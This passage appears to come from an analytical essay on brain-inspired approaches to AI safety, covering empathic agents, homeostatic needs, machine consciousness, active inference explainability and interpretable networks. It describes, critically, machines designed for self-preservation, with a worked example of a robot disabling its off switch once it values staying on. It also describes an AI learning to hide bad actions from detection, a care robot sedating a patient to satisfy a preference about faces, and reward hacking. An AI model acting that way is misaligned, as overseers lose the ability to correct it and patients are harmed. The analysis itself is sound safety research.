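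The group has also tried cognitive empathy. The AI Ethics and Governance Institute's *AI with Cognitive Empathy for Reducing Safety Risks of Others* (2022) describes a spiking network that infers when another agent's mistaken belief will lead it into danger, for instance because a wall blocks its view, and then steps in. The network's learning rule depends on a reward signal, and knowing about the mistake wouldn't by itself make a rescue rewarding, so this probably isn't a counterexample to Yoshida and Man, whose agents ignored a need they could observe.

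*Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) looks for shared feeling in an ordinary artificial neural network with two hidden layers of 17 neurons. One neuron in the second layer drives the network's "help" action. It receives input from neurons that respond to both the network's own distress and that of its partner, Toad, and from neurons that tell the two apart. The paper interprets this as a functional analogue of affective empathy. The wiring suggests that the network reuses its code for its own distress when it helps Toad. But the same wiring could be useful in a network that helped for some other reason, so the wiring alone can't show why this one helps.

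### Relief without help

Agents that share another's drive help because helping reduces their own. In these simulations, helping is the only way to reduce it, because the rescuer in Feng and colleagues' grid world can't leave or look away. If it could turn its sensors to the wall, it would no longer see the red that triggers its pain, and its pain would stop while its companion's continued. People also avoid the sight of suffering, as when they cross the road to avoid a beggar. An easy test would be to add a door to the grid world and see whether the agent left through it or used the switch to help its companion.

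Keramati and Gutkin describe something similar in animals. An animal can't measure how much a mouthful of food will nourish it, so they propose that its brain estimates this from the taste and calculates the reward from the estimate. This would explain why animals like saccharin, which has no calories, and why food delivered straight into a vein usually isn't rewarding even though it nourishes them. In the same way, a robot that reads distress from faces would be rewarded for sedating a patient, even if the cause of the distress remained.

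Solms's work suggests that a richer kind of feeling might not solve this problem. He describes a meeting where experts on animal and artificial consciousness voted on the most convincing test for feeling. They chose one in which zebrafish came to prefer the side of the tank where they received drugs such as cocaine or morphine. The drugs have no nutritional value, so the fish must be going there for the feeling. Solms made the same point about sex, which evolved to be pleasant because it leads to reproduction, though people mostly have it while trying not to reproduce. Chace joked that Solms wanted robots that hack their own reward systems, and Solms agreed that it was perverse. If Solms's agent passes a test of this kind, he will have evidence that it has feelings, but a safety researcher could take the same result as evidence that it pursues those feelings instead of what they are for.

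Even a perfectly accurate shared drive would cover only part of what caring involves. A robot that shared the hunger of a patient fasting before an operation would be driven to bring food. To leave the patient alone, it would have to respect their wishes as well as respond to their needs, and none of the experiments includes anything like a wish. None of them includes a person either. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026), one of the newest papers on the subject, is also a simulation study without human participants.

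A fixed weight is also a problem, because an agent that has one will keep feeding a partner that has stopped looking for its own food. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024), agents adjust how much they give according to the relationships they have learned, so that they can be generous without being exploited. This is sensible among agents that compete for the same resources, but a care robot would need to limit this adjustment, because the patients who need the most help are often the ones who can give nothing back.

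## What are the risks of machines that need and feel?

A care robot with needs of its own may object when a nurse tries to switch it off. Its designers hope the same needs will make it kinder to patients, but that depends on how they write those needs into its reward function. If the robot really feels these needs, people may also have obligations to it.

### Wanting to stay on

The designers of feeling machines build in a survival instinct. Man and Damasio want self-preservation to be the machine's overriding goal, and Solms told PRISM that his basic idea is a system whose only function is to do whatever it must to keep existing. Hawkins, Zador and LeCun all expected engineers to leave this instinct out, and their critics answered that a machine might still protect itself as a means to some other goal. That dispute hardly matters for machines designed to preserve themselves.

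LeCun argued that Russell's coffee robot would have no reason to preserve itself once it had delivered the coffee. A robot that values its own existence would still have one after finishing its task.

Russell's remedy, a robot that is unsure what people want, also becomes weaker if the robot values staying on for its own sake. In the earlier example, the robot believed that people switch it off only when the coffee would do harm. Leaving the switch alone was worth 0.8 and disabling it was worth 0.55. Suppose staying on is worth an extra amount s. There is a 0.2 chance that someone will switch the robot off, so leaving the switch alone is now worth 0.8 + 0.8s, while disabling it is worth 0.55 + s. If s is above 1.25, the robot disables the switch even though it is certain that people use it only for good reasons.

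Christov-Moore and colleagues could reply that their robot would be vulnerable but would also share other people's feelings, so its concern for itself would compete with its concern for others. That helps only if its concern for others is strong enough, and someone has to set how strong it is.

A better reply comes from Keramati and Gutkin's formula, in which an agent gets its reward from reducing a need. Under this formula, a robot with a full battery loses nothing when someone switches it off, and one with a low battery would only want to recharge first. Engineers could therefore give a machine target levels for energy and temperature without making it value its own existence. But such a machine is no longer the kind Solms describes, and it has less to lose than Man and Damasio wanted.

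In Damasio's version, bad actions would upset the machine's internal balance and good ones would steady it, according to Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, an article from Damasio's college. The article also warns that threatening an AI with shutdown might just teach it to avoid detection. Damasio's machine would have the same incentive if its balance suffered only when something detected the bad action. To avoid this, engineers would need code that recognises a bad action even when the machine hides it. Byrnes raised the same problem about penalties for lying.

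### Empathy for some people

People usually feel more for their friends than for strangers, and many become less generous when they are short of something themselves. A machine that shares others' needs could have both faults. An agent with a fixed weight on its partner's need already stops sharing when its own energy is low, and unequal weights can do more damage.

Suppose a robot gives a weight of 0.5 to the needs of Ana, whom it knows well, and 0.1 to those of Ben, a stranger. Ana's energy level is 0.4, Ben's is 0.6, and the set level for both is 1. If the robot takes 0.2 from Ben and gives it to Ana, their energy levels swap. Ana's drive falls by 0.20 and Ben's rises by 0.20, so their total need is unchanged. But the robot gains 0.10 from the fall in Ana's drive and loses only 0.02 from the rise in Ben's. It therefore gets a reward of 0.08 for stealing from Ben, which a robot with no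 empathy would have had no reason to do.

Engineers don't have to copy human favouritism. If a robot gave every patient equal weight, it would gain nothing from the theft in the example. But similarity can also affect how well a robot perceives a need. Yoshida and Man's 2025 agents interpreted their partner's expression by analogy with their own. A robot that works this way would help some patients less because it read their faces badly, even if it weighted all patients equally.

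Engineers could deal with scarcity by weighting people's needs so heavily that the robot always puts them first. Then the robot's own needs would hardly affect its choices, and people's safety would depend on that weighting. Vulnerability might still help the robot understand what hunger is, but it would no longer restrain the robot.

Supporters of machines that feel can point out that empathy without feeling has problems too. Roshni Lulla, a psychology PhD candidate at the University of Southern California, tries to get chatbots to adopt the "Dark Triad" of psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism. Crable reports that a little prompting is enough, and that the chatbots often become darker than the prompt requires. Strongly kind prompts leave them roughly neutral. This would make sense if the chatbots had learned to use kind language without feeling any concern. But Lulla uses publicly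 released models, which their developers have presumably trained to be polite, so a prompt may not be able to make them much kinder.

### Leaving the sufferer

In the food example, an agent that shares its partner's distress could get more reward by walking away than by helping. With the agent's energy level at 0.9, its partner's at 0.4 and a weight of 0.5, giving food had a reward of only 0.02. If the agent shares the need only while it can see the partner, leaving removes all of the shared need at once, for a reward of 0.18.

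In their food-passing simulation, Yoshida and Man based the shared reward on the Partner's true energy level, whether or not the Possessor could observe it. Programmers can do this in a simulation because the computer stores everyone's energy level. A robot on a hospital ward has to estimate need from faces, voices and records.

In Crable's article, Damasio says an empathic AI must "plan and behave as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself", which takes more than reacting to faces. A robot with a good world model would predict that a hungry patient will stay hungry after the robot leaves the room, and could count that against leaving. But it might then skip its rounds to avoid finding out who is hungry. Engineers could have it assume that patients it hasn't checked are getting hungrier. This seems workable for hunger, which rises predictably, but much harder for fear or grief.

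### Needs that can be satisfied

There is also a safety argument for giving machines bodily needs, and it doesn't require the machine to feel anything. Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher in Estonia, has made this argument since 2017. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (2025), which he wrote with a co-author who uses the name Three Laws, brings together several of his earlier posts.

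A standard example in AI safety is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) explains that such an AI would prefer a world without people because they might switch it off. An animal's needs, by contrast, have limits. Food is good for a hungry animal, but too much harms it. Pihlakas (2024), in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, argues that an agent with bounded goals of this kind gains less from extreme actions. *Research agenda for training aligned AIs* extends the idea beyond bodily needs to goals such as happiness and novelty, each with a comfortable range.

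A bounded goal can still lead to unlimited effort. A machine whose only goal is a full food store might surround it with walls, or build other machines to guard it. In the discussion of the 2025 post, Pihlakas replied that a sensible agent has many goals, should see diminishing returns from any one means, and remains responsible for whatever its sub-agents do.

To illustrate Pihlakas's point about diminishing returns, suppose thieves have an 8% chance of emptying the store, and each wall halves the risk. The first wall removes 4 percentage points of risk, the second 2, the third 1 and the fourth half a point. If the machine weighs the effort of building a wall as equal to three-quarters of a point, it will stop after three. But if it has a thousand idle robots and nothing else to do with them, it gives up almost nothing by building another wall and may keep building. His reply therefore depends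 on the machine having other goals that compete for its resources.

A bounded need can also give a machine a reason to seek resources if the machine cares about the distant future. A machine that wants a full battery today only has to recharge, but one that wants a full battery every day for the next thousand years has a reason to acquire a power station. Bounded needs therefore look safest when the machine also cares mainly about the near future.

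An agent with several needs also has to balance them. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, developers usually combine objectives by weighting and adding them, whereas every animal can balance its needs in a changing world. Simple addition can let a large success on one objective hide a failure on another. Pihlakas wants safety goals to behave more like constraints. An agent could trade them off a little, but each goal's weight would grow exponentially as the agent strayed further from the safe range, so that no amount of gold, for example, could make up for dying of thirst.

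He has turned these ideas into a set of grid worlds for testing agents. In one, an agent must keep its food and water within healthy ranges while it collects gold and silver coins. Others contain predators, or food that stops growing back if the agent eats all of it. In the cooperation tests, an agent scores each time it lets another agent reach the resources.

### Testing language models on bounded needs

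In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave similar problems, without the grids, to two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. At each step, a model received the current state, its rewards and the full history, and replied with one or two whole numbers. The third column below follows from the rules of each task.

| Task | What happens at each step | What a good player does |
|---|---|---|
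| Renewable resource | The model harvests from a stock of up to 20 units, and what it leaves grows | Leaves about 14 units, and so harvests between five and six every step |
| One need | Chance changes the level by between −5 and +3, and the model can add to it | Adds about one unit a step on average, and stays within 10 of the target |
| Two needs | The same, with two independent levels | Keeps both levels within range |
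| Two unlimited goals | The model divides up to 10 units between two running totals | Keeps the totals close together |

These tasks don't reward greed. When the model has one need, it earns 1 point for each unit it adds but loses 110 points if the level is 11 above the target. In the last task, the totals start at 110 and 120. Putting all 10 units into the smaller total earns about 8.7 points and removes the imbalance. Putting them into the larger one earns about 8.0 points but brings a penalty of 9 for imbalance.

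Each model played each task ten times, with 100 steps per run. In some runs it did well throughout. In many others it behaved sensibly for tens of steps and then went wrong, although its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) still had plenty of room. Sometimes it pushed a level far above the target, by larger and larger amounts. Sometimes it pursued one goal and neglected the other, or fell into a repetitive pattern the task didn't call for. Pihlakas and Kuriakose think these failures look like those of a runaway optimiser, even though the models seemed to understand their objectives.

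Pihlakas and Kuriakose allow that the models may have been imitating their own earlier answers, which would be less alarming. A model that has just replied 3, 4 and 5 may reply 6 because that continues the sequence, without seeking more of anything. The two explanations are hard to separate because the researchers found the patterns partly by reading the logs. The models were also small ones from 2024, and developers have since released far more capable ones.

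The experiment is only weak evidence against designing machines with bounded needs, because these models read about the rewards in the tasks but weren't trained on them. It does suggest that describing a bounded need to a language model is a poor substitute for giving it one.

### If the machine can suffer

If Solms is right about feeling, a machine feels bad when it is far from its set levels. The design that is supposed to make it care about people would then also make it able to suffer. Because software is easy to copy, there could be a million copies of one unhappy machine.

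The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a global moratorium on research that risks creating artificial suffering. *Artificial consciousness* gives the end date as 2050 and describes a possible compromise, which Metzinger and others have discussed, in which a machine would be conscious but suffer little because its experiences resembled Buddhist meditative states. This would conflict with the plan for empathic robots, because a robot that isn't troubled by its own unmet needs may not be troubled by those of others.

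The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that computation is enough for feeling. Butlin and Lappas (2025) compare his view with Solms's in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*. Both think brains build predictive models of the self and its surroundings to keep the organism alive. Solms believes that an artificial system would be conscious if it built such models while maintaining itself and balancing several needs. Seth argues that consciousness requires life. In his view, prediction in a brain depends on what the brain is made of and is continuous with the metabolism by which cells maintain themselves.

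Solms's present agent exists only in a virtual world, so it has no metabolism. If Seth is right, it does not suffer when it runs short of what it needs. Yoshida and Man's agents would still share food or refuse to, because their behaviour follows from their rewards whether or not they feel anything. Seth's doubts therefore matter much more for what people owe such machines than for whether the machines are safe.

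Butlin and Lappas think nobody can justify much confidence either way about machine consciousness. They cite the philosopher David Chalmers, who in 2023 suggested at least a 25% chance of conscious successors to language models within a decade. They also ask whether destroying a machine that matters morally would be like killing an animal, and whether people may confine it or keep it under surveillance. These questions are difficult for safety researchers because they want to be able to destroy, confine and monitor AI systems.

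They oppose Metzinger's moratorium, mainly because they think well-aimed research could reduce the risk of AI suffering on a large scale. It could teach developers how to avoid consciousness, or how to test for it. They add that stopping the research wouldn't remove the danger, because developers might create conscious systems by accident. Their example is Perceiver, an AI architecture that turned out to have some elements of a "global workspace", a feature that one prominent theory links to consciousness. Its designers had not been aiming for that. These are good reasons to continue studying the subject, but weaker ones for building machines that might suffer. Butlin and Lappas answer that substantial progress will probably require some experimental systems, and propose five principles for organisations:

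1. Give priority to research that helps to prevent AI suffering and to explain the benefits and risks of conscious machines.
2. Build such machines only if this contributes significantly to that research, and take effective steps to limit suffering.
3. Move forward gradually, with strict safety protocols and advice from outside experts.
4. Share knowledge, but keep back details that would help irresponsible people to build conscious machines.
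5. Admit uncertainty, and don't make overconfident or misleading claims.

Conscium funded Butlin's work on the paper, and Lappas is affiliated with the company, so Conscium helped produce standards that people might use to judge it. The principles are voluntary. Butlin and Lappas concede that the principles may fail where the incentives to ignore them are strong, and they expect that laws will probably become necessary.

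### What Solms and Conscium have promised

Conscium's stated aims are cautious. Chace writes in *Machine consciousness* that the company wants to develop agreed markers of consciousness and a consensus on whether people should build conscious machines. Its advisory board includes both Seth and Solms, so it will at least hear opposing views. But these aims don't commit the company to stop if the consensus is against building conscious machines.

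Solms told PRISM that his team was drawing up a list of tests and would seek other researchers' agreement on them before testing its agent. The team answers to its university's ethics committees. Solms wants conscious machines to be covered by rules like those for animal research. He says he has no interest in exploiting the machines, which sounds to him like slavery.

He describes the main benefit of his work as purely scientific, since it would show how consciousness works. That benefit wouldn't be enough under the second principle, although his tests might qualify. He thinks people should start drafting guidelines now, but expects the field to settle what is acceptable only once an agent has passed the tests. If his theory is correct, that agent could have been suffering for some time by then.

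Solms's team held a workshop with the bioethics group at its institute about two years before the interview, and the ethicists were terrified. Solms was astonished, because the work was elementary and he considered the danger to people remote. When Chace asked whether the ethicists had calmed down since, Solms replied that his team had become more careful about whom it spoke to. Butlin and Lappas would presumably prefer the team to consult more outsiders. Solms accepts that the risk would grow if someone put the same mechanism into a much more intelligent agent. He believes someone will build conscious machines if that is possible, and he would rather scientists like him did it.

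In his book, he plans to switch the machine off if he succeeds, patent the method, give the patent to a nonprofit and organise a symposium, according to a reader's summary on the page of the Effective Altruism Forum post *We probably shouldn't solve consciousness*. The nonprofit could then refuse to license the method to companies it didn't trust. But a patent has to explain an invention well enough for other specialists to reproduce it, the kind of detail the fourth principle would keep back. A patent also expires after about 20 years and has no force in countries that haven't granted it.

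## Are active inference systems explainable by design?

Karl Friston, who helped Mark Solms turn his account of feeling into algorithms, was also chief science officer of VERSES, a company that tried to build general AI from active inference. On this theory, an agent can reduce surprise by changing its beliefs to fit what it observes, or by acting so that it observes what it expects and prefers. VERSES and Friston argued that people can inspect such an agent to find out why it acted.

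### The claim

In *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (2022), Friston, Ramstead and colleagues argue that AI systems need explicit beliefs about the world, each with a measure of confidence. They call most current AI a black box, partly because users can't tell how confident it is. An active inference agent's model also includes its preferences, written as prior beliefs about what is likely to happen to the agent. An investigator could therefore look up what the agent believed, how sure it was and what it preferred.

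Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues (2023) go further in *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference*, writing that committing to such a model "dissolves the explainability problem" at one level, because people have direct access to the agent's beliefs. They also propose an agent that monitors its own thinking on three levels. The bottom level chooses actions, the middle level takes the bottom level's conclusions as data and directs attention, and the top level tracks where that attention is. A language model would then put the agent's reasons into ordinary words.

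The seven people who proposed this system all gave VERSES as an affiliation, and they neither built it nor tried it on users. They acknowledge two weaknesses. The person checking the system has to be "fluent" in such models, which few nurses or patients would be. Everyone else would need help from a language model, which the proposal describes as a black box, so ordinary users would get their explanations from the part of the system that is hardest to check.

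### A model small enough to read

Suppose a care robot has to work out whether a patient is in pain. Its model has two hidden states, "in pain" and "comfortable", and the robot can observe only the patient's face. Before it looks, it gives each state a probability of 0.5. Its engineers have set the probability of a grimace at 0.9 for patients in pain and 0.2 for comfortable patients.

When the patient grimaces, the robot multiplies each prior by the matching likelihood, which gives 0.45 for pain and 0.10 for comfort. It then divides 0.45 by the total of 0.55 to get a 0.82 probability that she is in pain. A nurse who doubts this can trace it back to the 0.2 likelihood that a comfortable patient grimaces, and object that it is too low for this patient, who grimaces often. If the right likelihood for her is 0.6, the probability that she is in pain falls to 0.6.

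To choose an action, the robot calculates the expected free energy of each option and takes the lowest:

G(a) = Σ Q(o|a) ln[Q(o|a) / P(o)] + Σ Q(s|a) H[P(o|s)]

The first sum is the risk. It compares Q(o|a), the probability of each outcome o if the robot takes action a, with P(o), the probability the engineers assigned to that outcome to express their preference. The risk is zero when the two match and grows as they differ more. The second sum is the ambiguity, which is how unsure the robot would be about its observations even if it knew the hidden state s. H stands for entropy, which for two outcomes is highest when they are equally likely.

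The engineers set the preferences at 0.9 for a calm face and 0.1 for a grimace. The robot can wait, give a painkiller that reduces the probability of pain to 0.10, or sedate the patient heavily. Sedation does nothing for the pain, but it makes a grimace unlikely whatever she feels. (Rounding makes the first total look 0.01 too low.)

| Action | Probability of pain | Probability of a grimace | Risk | Ambiguity | Total |
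|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.82 | 0.77 | 1.27 | 0.36 | 1.62 |
| Give a painkiller | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Sedate | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The robot sedates her, and anyone who can follow the arithmetic can see why. But the model is easy to read mainly because people wrote it. They named the two states and supplied the likelihoods and preferences, and the robot only did the calculation. A hand-written model this small would be easy to read under almost any theory of intelligence.

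### A clear record of a bad decision

The robot's log would accurately record the sedation. It would show that the robot assigned a probability of 0.82 to the patient remaining in pain and 0.95 to her looking calm. The engineers specified a preference about her face when they cared about her pain. The distress detector in Yann LeCun's design could go wrong in the same way.

The explicit model helps here because an engineer who read the log, or ran the model before the robot met any patients, could move the preference from the patient's face to the hidden state. If the robot's preferences are 0.9 for comfort and 0.1 for pain, and it calculates the risk from those states, sedation scores 1.63 and the painkiller 0.48, so the robot gives the painkiller. This is the strongest argument for the kind of system VERSES wanted to build, but it depends on the model having a state called "in pain" that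 means what the engineers think it means.

Active inference doesn't specify which preferences engineers should give an agent. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that any bounded utility can be rewritten as a distribution of preferences without losing anything. For example, giving a calm face a preference of 0.9 and a grimace 0.1 is the same as making the calm face worth 2.2 more points, because the natural logarithm of 0.9/0.1 is about 2.2. An active inference agent can therefore have almost any goal a reward-seeking agent can, including bad ones.

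Friston and colleagues think it matters how an agent's preferences combine. They describe Bayesian reinforcement learning, in which an agent seeks reward while tracking its own uncertainty, as a special case of active inference. Such an agent has one very precise preference, for reward, and only vague preferences about everything else. Their agents would satisfy many preferences together, some strict and some loose. This might discourage extreme behaviour, for the reasons Roland Pihlakas gives for bounded needs, but it also means there are more preferences to get right. Friston and colleagues compare the strict preferences to LeCun's intrinsic costs, so Steven Byrnes's objection to those costs applies here too.

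They also write that an intelligent agent should seek observations consistent with its continued existence. An agent with that preference would have a reason to prevent people from switching it off, as would the machine Solms wants to build. Engineers can use the mathematics without including this preference, and the ward robot above does not have it.

Friston and colleagues' answer to the alignment problem is "sympathetic" intelligence, in which an agent shares parts of its model with people and can take their point of view. This would help the robot understand the patient, but Yoshida and Man's agents could observe a partner's hunger and still let the partner starve. A good predator also has an excellent model of its prey, and Friston and colleagues seem aware of the difficulty, since they warn against ending up with something like the relationship between predators and prey.

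### What AXIOM learns for itself

A real ward robot would need far more than two hidden states. If the chance of a grimace depended on ten yes-or-no conditions, the engineers would have to fill in 1,024 probabilities, and with 20 conditions, over a million. They can avoid this by assuming that most things don't affect one another, but they must either choose those assumptions themselves or have the system learn them.

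Researchers at VERSES and several universities built a system that does some of both. *AXIOM* (2025) describes an agent that learns to play simple video games from the pixels on the screen. Its model has four parts:

- The first groups pixels into objects.
- The second sorts objects into types by colour and shape.
- The third learns a set of simple motions, such as falling or bouncing.
- The fourth learns how objects interact, and uses this to predict each object's next motion and the next reward.

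AXIOM's designers chose to describe each object with ten numbers, covering its position, velocity, colour, size and how long it has been out of sight. They also limited the agent to considering only the nearest other object when it predicts an interaction. AXIOM learns how many objects, types, motions and kinds of interaction a game needs. It adds a component when the existing ones explain new data badly, and every 500 frames it tries to merge the components that describe interactions.

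The team compared AXIOM with two deep learning agents, BBF and DreamerV3, on ten games, with only 10,000 steps of play in each. In Hunt, AXIOM's average total reward was 206, against 4 for BBF and 6 for DreamerV3. It did this with at most 1.6 million parameters, while DreamerV3 has 420 million. The team claims that AXIOM did at least as well as both rivals in every game, but the paper's table gives it lower averages than either in Cross (−68, against −48 and −27) and Drive (−49, against −37 and −45). AXIOM still learned impressively fast, but a high score doesn't make an agent easy to understand.

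The main evidence for interpretability is a figure from a game called Impact. It plots where AXIOM expects reward or punishment, and shows a patch of expected punishment at the bottom of the screen, where the player would miss the ball. Readers can follow the figure because the designers defined position and reward. The clusters that AXIOM learns are harder to follow because they have no predefined names, and its fourth part can hold up to 5,000 of them. Inspecting that many for a minute each would take 83 hours. Merging clusters reduces that work, and in one game the number in use falls sharply during training.

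A robustness test offers better evidence. Halfway through a game, the team changed the colours of the objects. AXIOM treated them as new types and had to relearn how they moved, so its score dropped for a while. The researchers knew which part of the model used colour, so they could prepare AXIOM to recognise the objects by shape instead, which rescued its performance. The structure therefore helped people who knew the system well to fix a fault, but the test doesn't show whether a hospital inspector could do the same.

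The experiments also revealed a problem with the objective. AXIOM's version of expected free energy rewards the agent for gaining information as well as scoring points. When the team removed the reward for information, the average score in Cross rose from −68 to −7. They explain that this reward can draw the agent to informative states that lose it points. *Math for AI safety* describes valuing information as a second kind of preference, about what the agent learns instead of what happens in the world. A ward robot that values information too highly might prod a patient to find out how she reacts. Its log could show the reason, but engineers would still have to decide how much weight it can safely give to information.

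AXIOM's designers say its main limitation is its reliance on hand-made assumptions. They want later versions to infer these assumptions from data, so that the method can handle more complex games such as Minecraft. This would probably make the system more capable, but it could also make it harder to interpret, because the readable labels come from the part that people designed. If a future version learned its own concept of pain, engineers would have to find that concept before they could attach a preference to it. Byrnes's plan has the same difficulty with emotion concepts.

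Later work hasn't removed the trade-off. *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (2025), which is about scaling up such models, says that AXIOM relies on assumptions suited to arcade games, such as separate objects that rarely interact. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that seeks the observations most likely to show which of a set of plausible structures its model should have. The paper demonstrates this on a small puzzle with three balls. If people write the candidate structures, they will probably understand the one the agent chooses, but the agent can only choose the right structure if one of those people has already thought of it.

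### Testing explanations on people

An explanation should let people do something they couldn't do without it, such as predict the agent's next action or find the cause of a mistake. Researchers have tested explanations this way for other kinds of agent. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) tested whether explanations helped people who were not AI experts identify the causes of an agent's failures more accurately. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), 29 people predicted an agent's next move, first without explanations and then with them.

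The main experiments on AXIOM measured reward, computing time and robustness, but not whether people could predict AXIOM's behaviour better after looking at its model. Albarracin and colleagues ran no experiments. These papers give good reason to expect that a small, hand-labelled model will be understandable, but very little evidence about whether a large model that has learned most of its structure will be.

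Researchers could test this fairly easily. They could show one group the ward robot's table without the last column, show another group only a record of the robot's past behaviour, and ask both what the robot will do next. They could then repeat the test with hundreds of learned clusters in place of the two states. If the first group did no better than the second on the larger model, the explicit structure would no longer explain much to them.

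The test should also check whether people trust the robot for good reasons. The designers of the world-model experiment expected explanations to increase trust, which is desirable only if the agent is trustworthy. Someone who understands the sedation log should trust the robot less. In the other study, researchers expected people to make worse predictions when an explanation contained invented details. This matters for Albarracin and colleagues' interface because a language model might report that the robot sedated the patient to relieve her distress and leave out the 0.82.

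### VERSES's promises and its retreat from AI

VERSES made its boldest public claim in December 2023, in an open letter to OpenAI's board. The letter appealed to OpenAI to act on its charter's promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. The white paper by Friston and colleagues had also been optimistic, with a timeframe of one year for the stage it equated with AGI and eight years for a shared form of superintelligence. AXIOM, which came out about 17 months after the letter, learned to play simple games. It was good research, but it doesn't suggest that VERSES had been close to AGI.

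The company's researchers also supported P2874, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers for what its working group calls the Spatial Web. Friston and colleagues wanted AI systems to exchange beliefs in a common language, with each message carrying its probabilities, its origin and the part of the shared model it refers to. Albarracin and colleagues, who disclosed that they contributed to the working group, hoped that standard models would help make larger systems explainable.

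A common language could help someone compare the robots of two hospitals, since "in pain" would mean the same thing in both, but it wouldn't settle which preferences a robot should be allowed to have. Friston and colleagues acknowledge more broadly that their approach doesn't remove the dangers of bias in AI, and say that some combination of new social policies, regulation and ethical norms will probably be necessary.

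VERSES did not get far enough to show whether its approach would work at scale. VERSES (2026) announced in February that its founders, Gabriel René and Dan Mapes, had resigned for personal reasons. In April, it extended a contract with a large investment firm, for which it had built an active inference model of financial markets. The two companies planned to assess how effective such models were in the firm's daily work, which might have provided some evidence from outside the laboratory.

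On 18 June, VERSES announced that it would stop all AI research and development and not continue its work with the investment firm. It cited its shortage of capital, the state of its product and the time it would need to earn revenue. Friston resigned. The president and the chief technology officer also resigned, after disagreements with the board over issues that included the company's failure to pay some employees wages they had earned.

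These were mostly commercial problems, so they aren't evidence against the explainability claim, but they make VERSES unlikely to test it. The team published the code for training AXIOM, so other researchers could test how well people understand what the system has learned.

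## Does resemblance to the brain make an AI system easier to interpret?

People can read VERSES's models mainly because someone named their parts. Some researchers hope to make a network readable without that labelling by giving it some of the brain's physical properties. Neuroscientists still can't explain how the brain does most of what it does, but engineers don't have to copy all of it, and some of its properties could plausibly make a network easier to follow.

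"Biological plausibility" covers several such properties, and a network can have one without the others:

| Property | In nature | How it could help an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse activity | Few cells in the cortex fire at once | Each decision involves fewer units |
| Few connections | A neuron connects to a tiny share of the others | It is easier to trace what affects a unit |
| Local connections | Long connections cost energy and space, so most are short | Units that work together sit together |
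| Modules | Groups of cells specialise | People can study one group at a time |
| Fixed anatomical roles | A region does much the same job in most people | People know where to look |
| Small size | A roundworm gets by with 302 neurons | One person might read the whole network |

### Short wires

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, tested local connections and modules together. In an ordinary artificial network, a neuron's position within its layer means nothing, because shuffling the layer changes nothing. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, gives every neuron a place on a flat sheet and charges the network for its wiring. In simplified form, training minimises

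prediction error + λ × Σ (length of connection × strength of connection)

where λ sets how much the wiring matters. A connection of strength 0.5 across a distance of 4 costs as much as one of strength 2 across a distance of 1. Every so often, the method also swaps neurons within a layer if this shortens the wiring.

On a small problem where a network had to calculate two unrelated formulas, it split into two separate parts, each using only the inputs its formula needed. On another problem, Liu and colleagues compared the full method with an ordinary penalty on connection strength, which ignores length. The ordinary penalty removed many connections but didn't produce clear modules. Favouring short connections therefore seems to encourage modularity more than sparsity alone does, although the comparison relied on looking at the diagrams.

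Performance fell modestly. Accuracy at recognising handwritten digits dropped from 98.5% to 98.0%, which means about a third more mistakes. On two of the three formula tasks, the error rose roughly eightfold and elevenfold, but it started very low.

The diagrams can also mislead. One network learned to add numbers on a "clock" with 59 hours and formed three modules, which Liu and colleagues compare to voters in a majority vote. Removing a single module cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, depending on the module, although a majority vote of three should survive the loss of one voter. The diagram showed the modules, but the researchers had to remove them to discover how much they depended on one another. The diagrams also include weak connections, but as lines too thin to see.

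In an experiment that matters more for safety, Liu and colleagues added random changes of about a millionth to a network's starting weights (the strengths of its connections). After training, the modules were mostly in the same places, but the wiring from the second layer to the output was quite different. Someone who had mapped one network would have to redo part of the work for another that started out almost identical. All of these networks were small enough to train on a laptop within two hours, and Liu and colleagues don't know whether the method works on larger problems.

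### Fixed roles and very small networks

Giving each part of a system a fixed role would make nearly identical systems easier to interpret, because each part would do the same job in every copy. The best test so far is probably the colour change used to test AXIOM, which researchers could deal with because they knew which part of the system used colour.

However, knowing what a part is for is different from knowing how it works. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a parable from 2014, describes a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She finds that the ones with display problems all have damage to the video card. She correctly concludes that the card matters for the display, but she still doesn't know how it produces a picture. Her discovery would be enough to repair the computer, but that kind of knowledge wouldn't be enough to predict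 what a machine with an undamaged planning module will plan.

"Liquid" networks, whose neurons respond faster or slower depending on their input, are attractive mainly because they are small. In *Neural Circuit Policies Enabling Auditable Autonomy* (2020), Lechner, Hasani and colleagues used one to keep a car in its lane. The network's design borrows from the roundworm's nervous system, and its 19 control neurons and 253 connections would fit in a diagram on one page.

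But a conventional image-processing network first has to turn the camera's view into a few numbers for the 19 control neurons. If it overlooks a cyclist, someone inspecting the control neurons will see only that they received the wrong numbers. Even a small nervous system can also be hard to understand. Biologists published a map of the roundworm's wiring in 1986 and are still working out how its 302 neurons produce its behaviour.

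### A synapse for currencies

The company Pathway makes a bolder claim, about sparse activity. In *The Dragon Hatchling*, Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025) describe a language model that they call biologically plausible and designed for interpretability. They want people to be able to predict an AI's behaviour over long tasks from short tests, because a system that behaves well for an hour may not do so for weeks. They have not yet developed the mathematics for such predictions, but they report experiments on interpretability.

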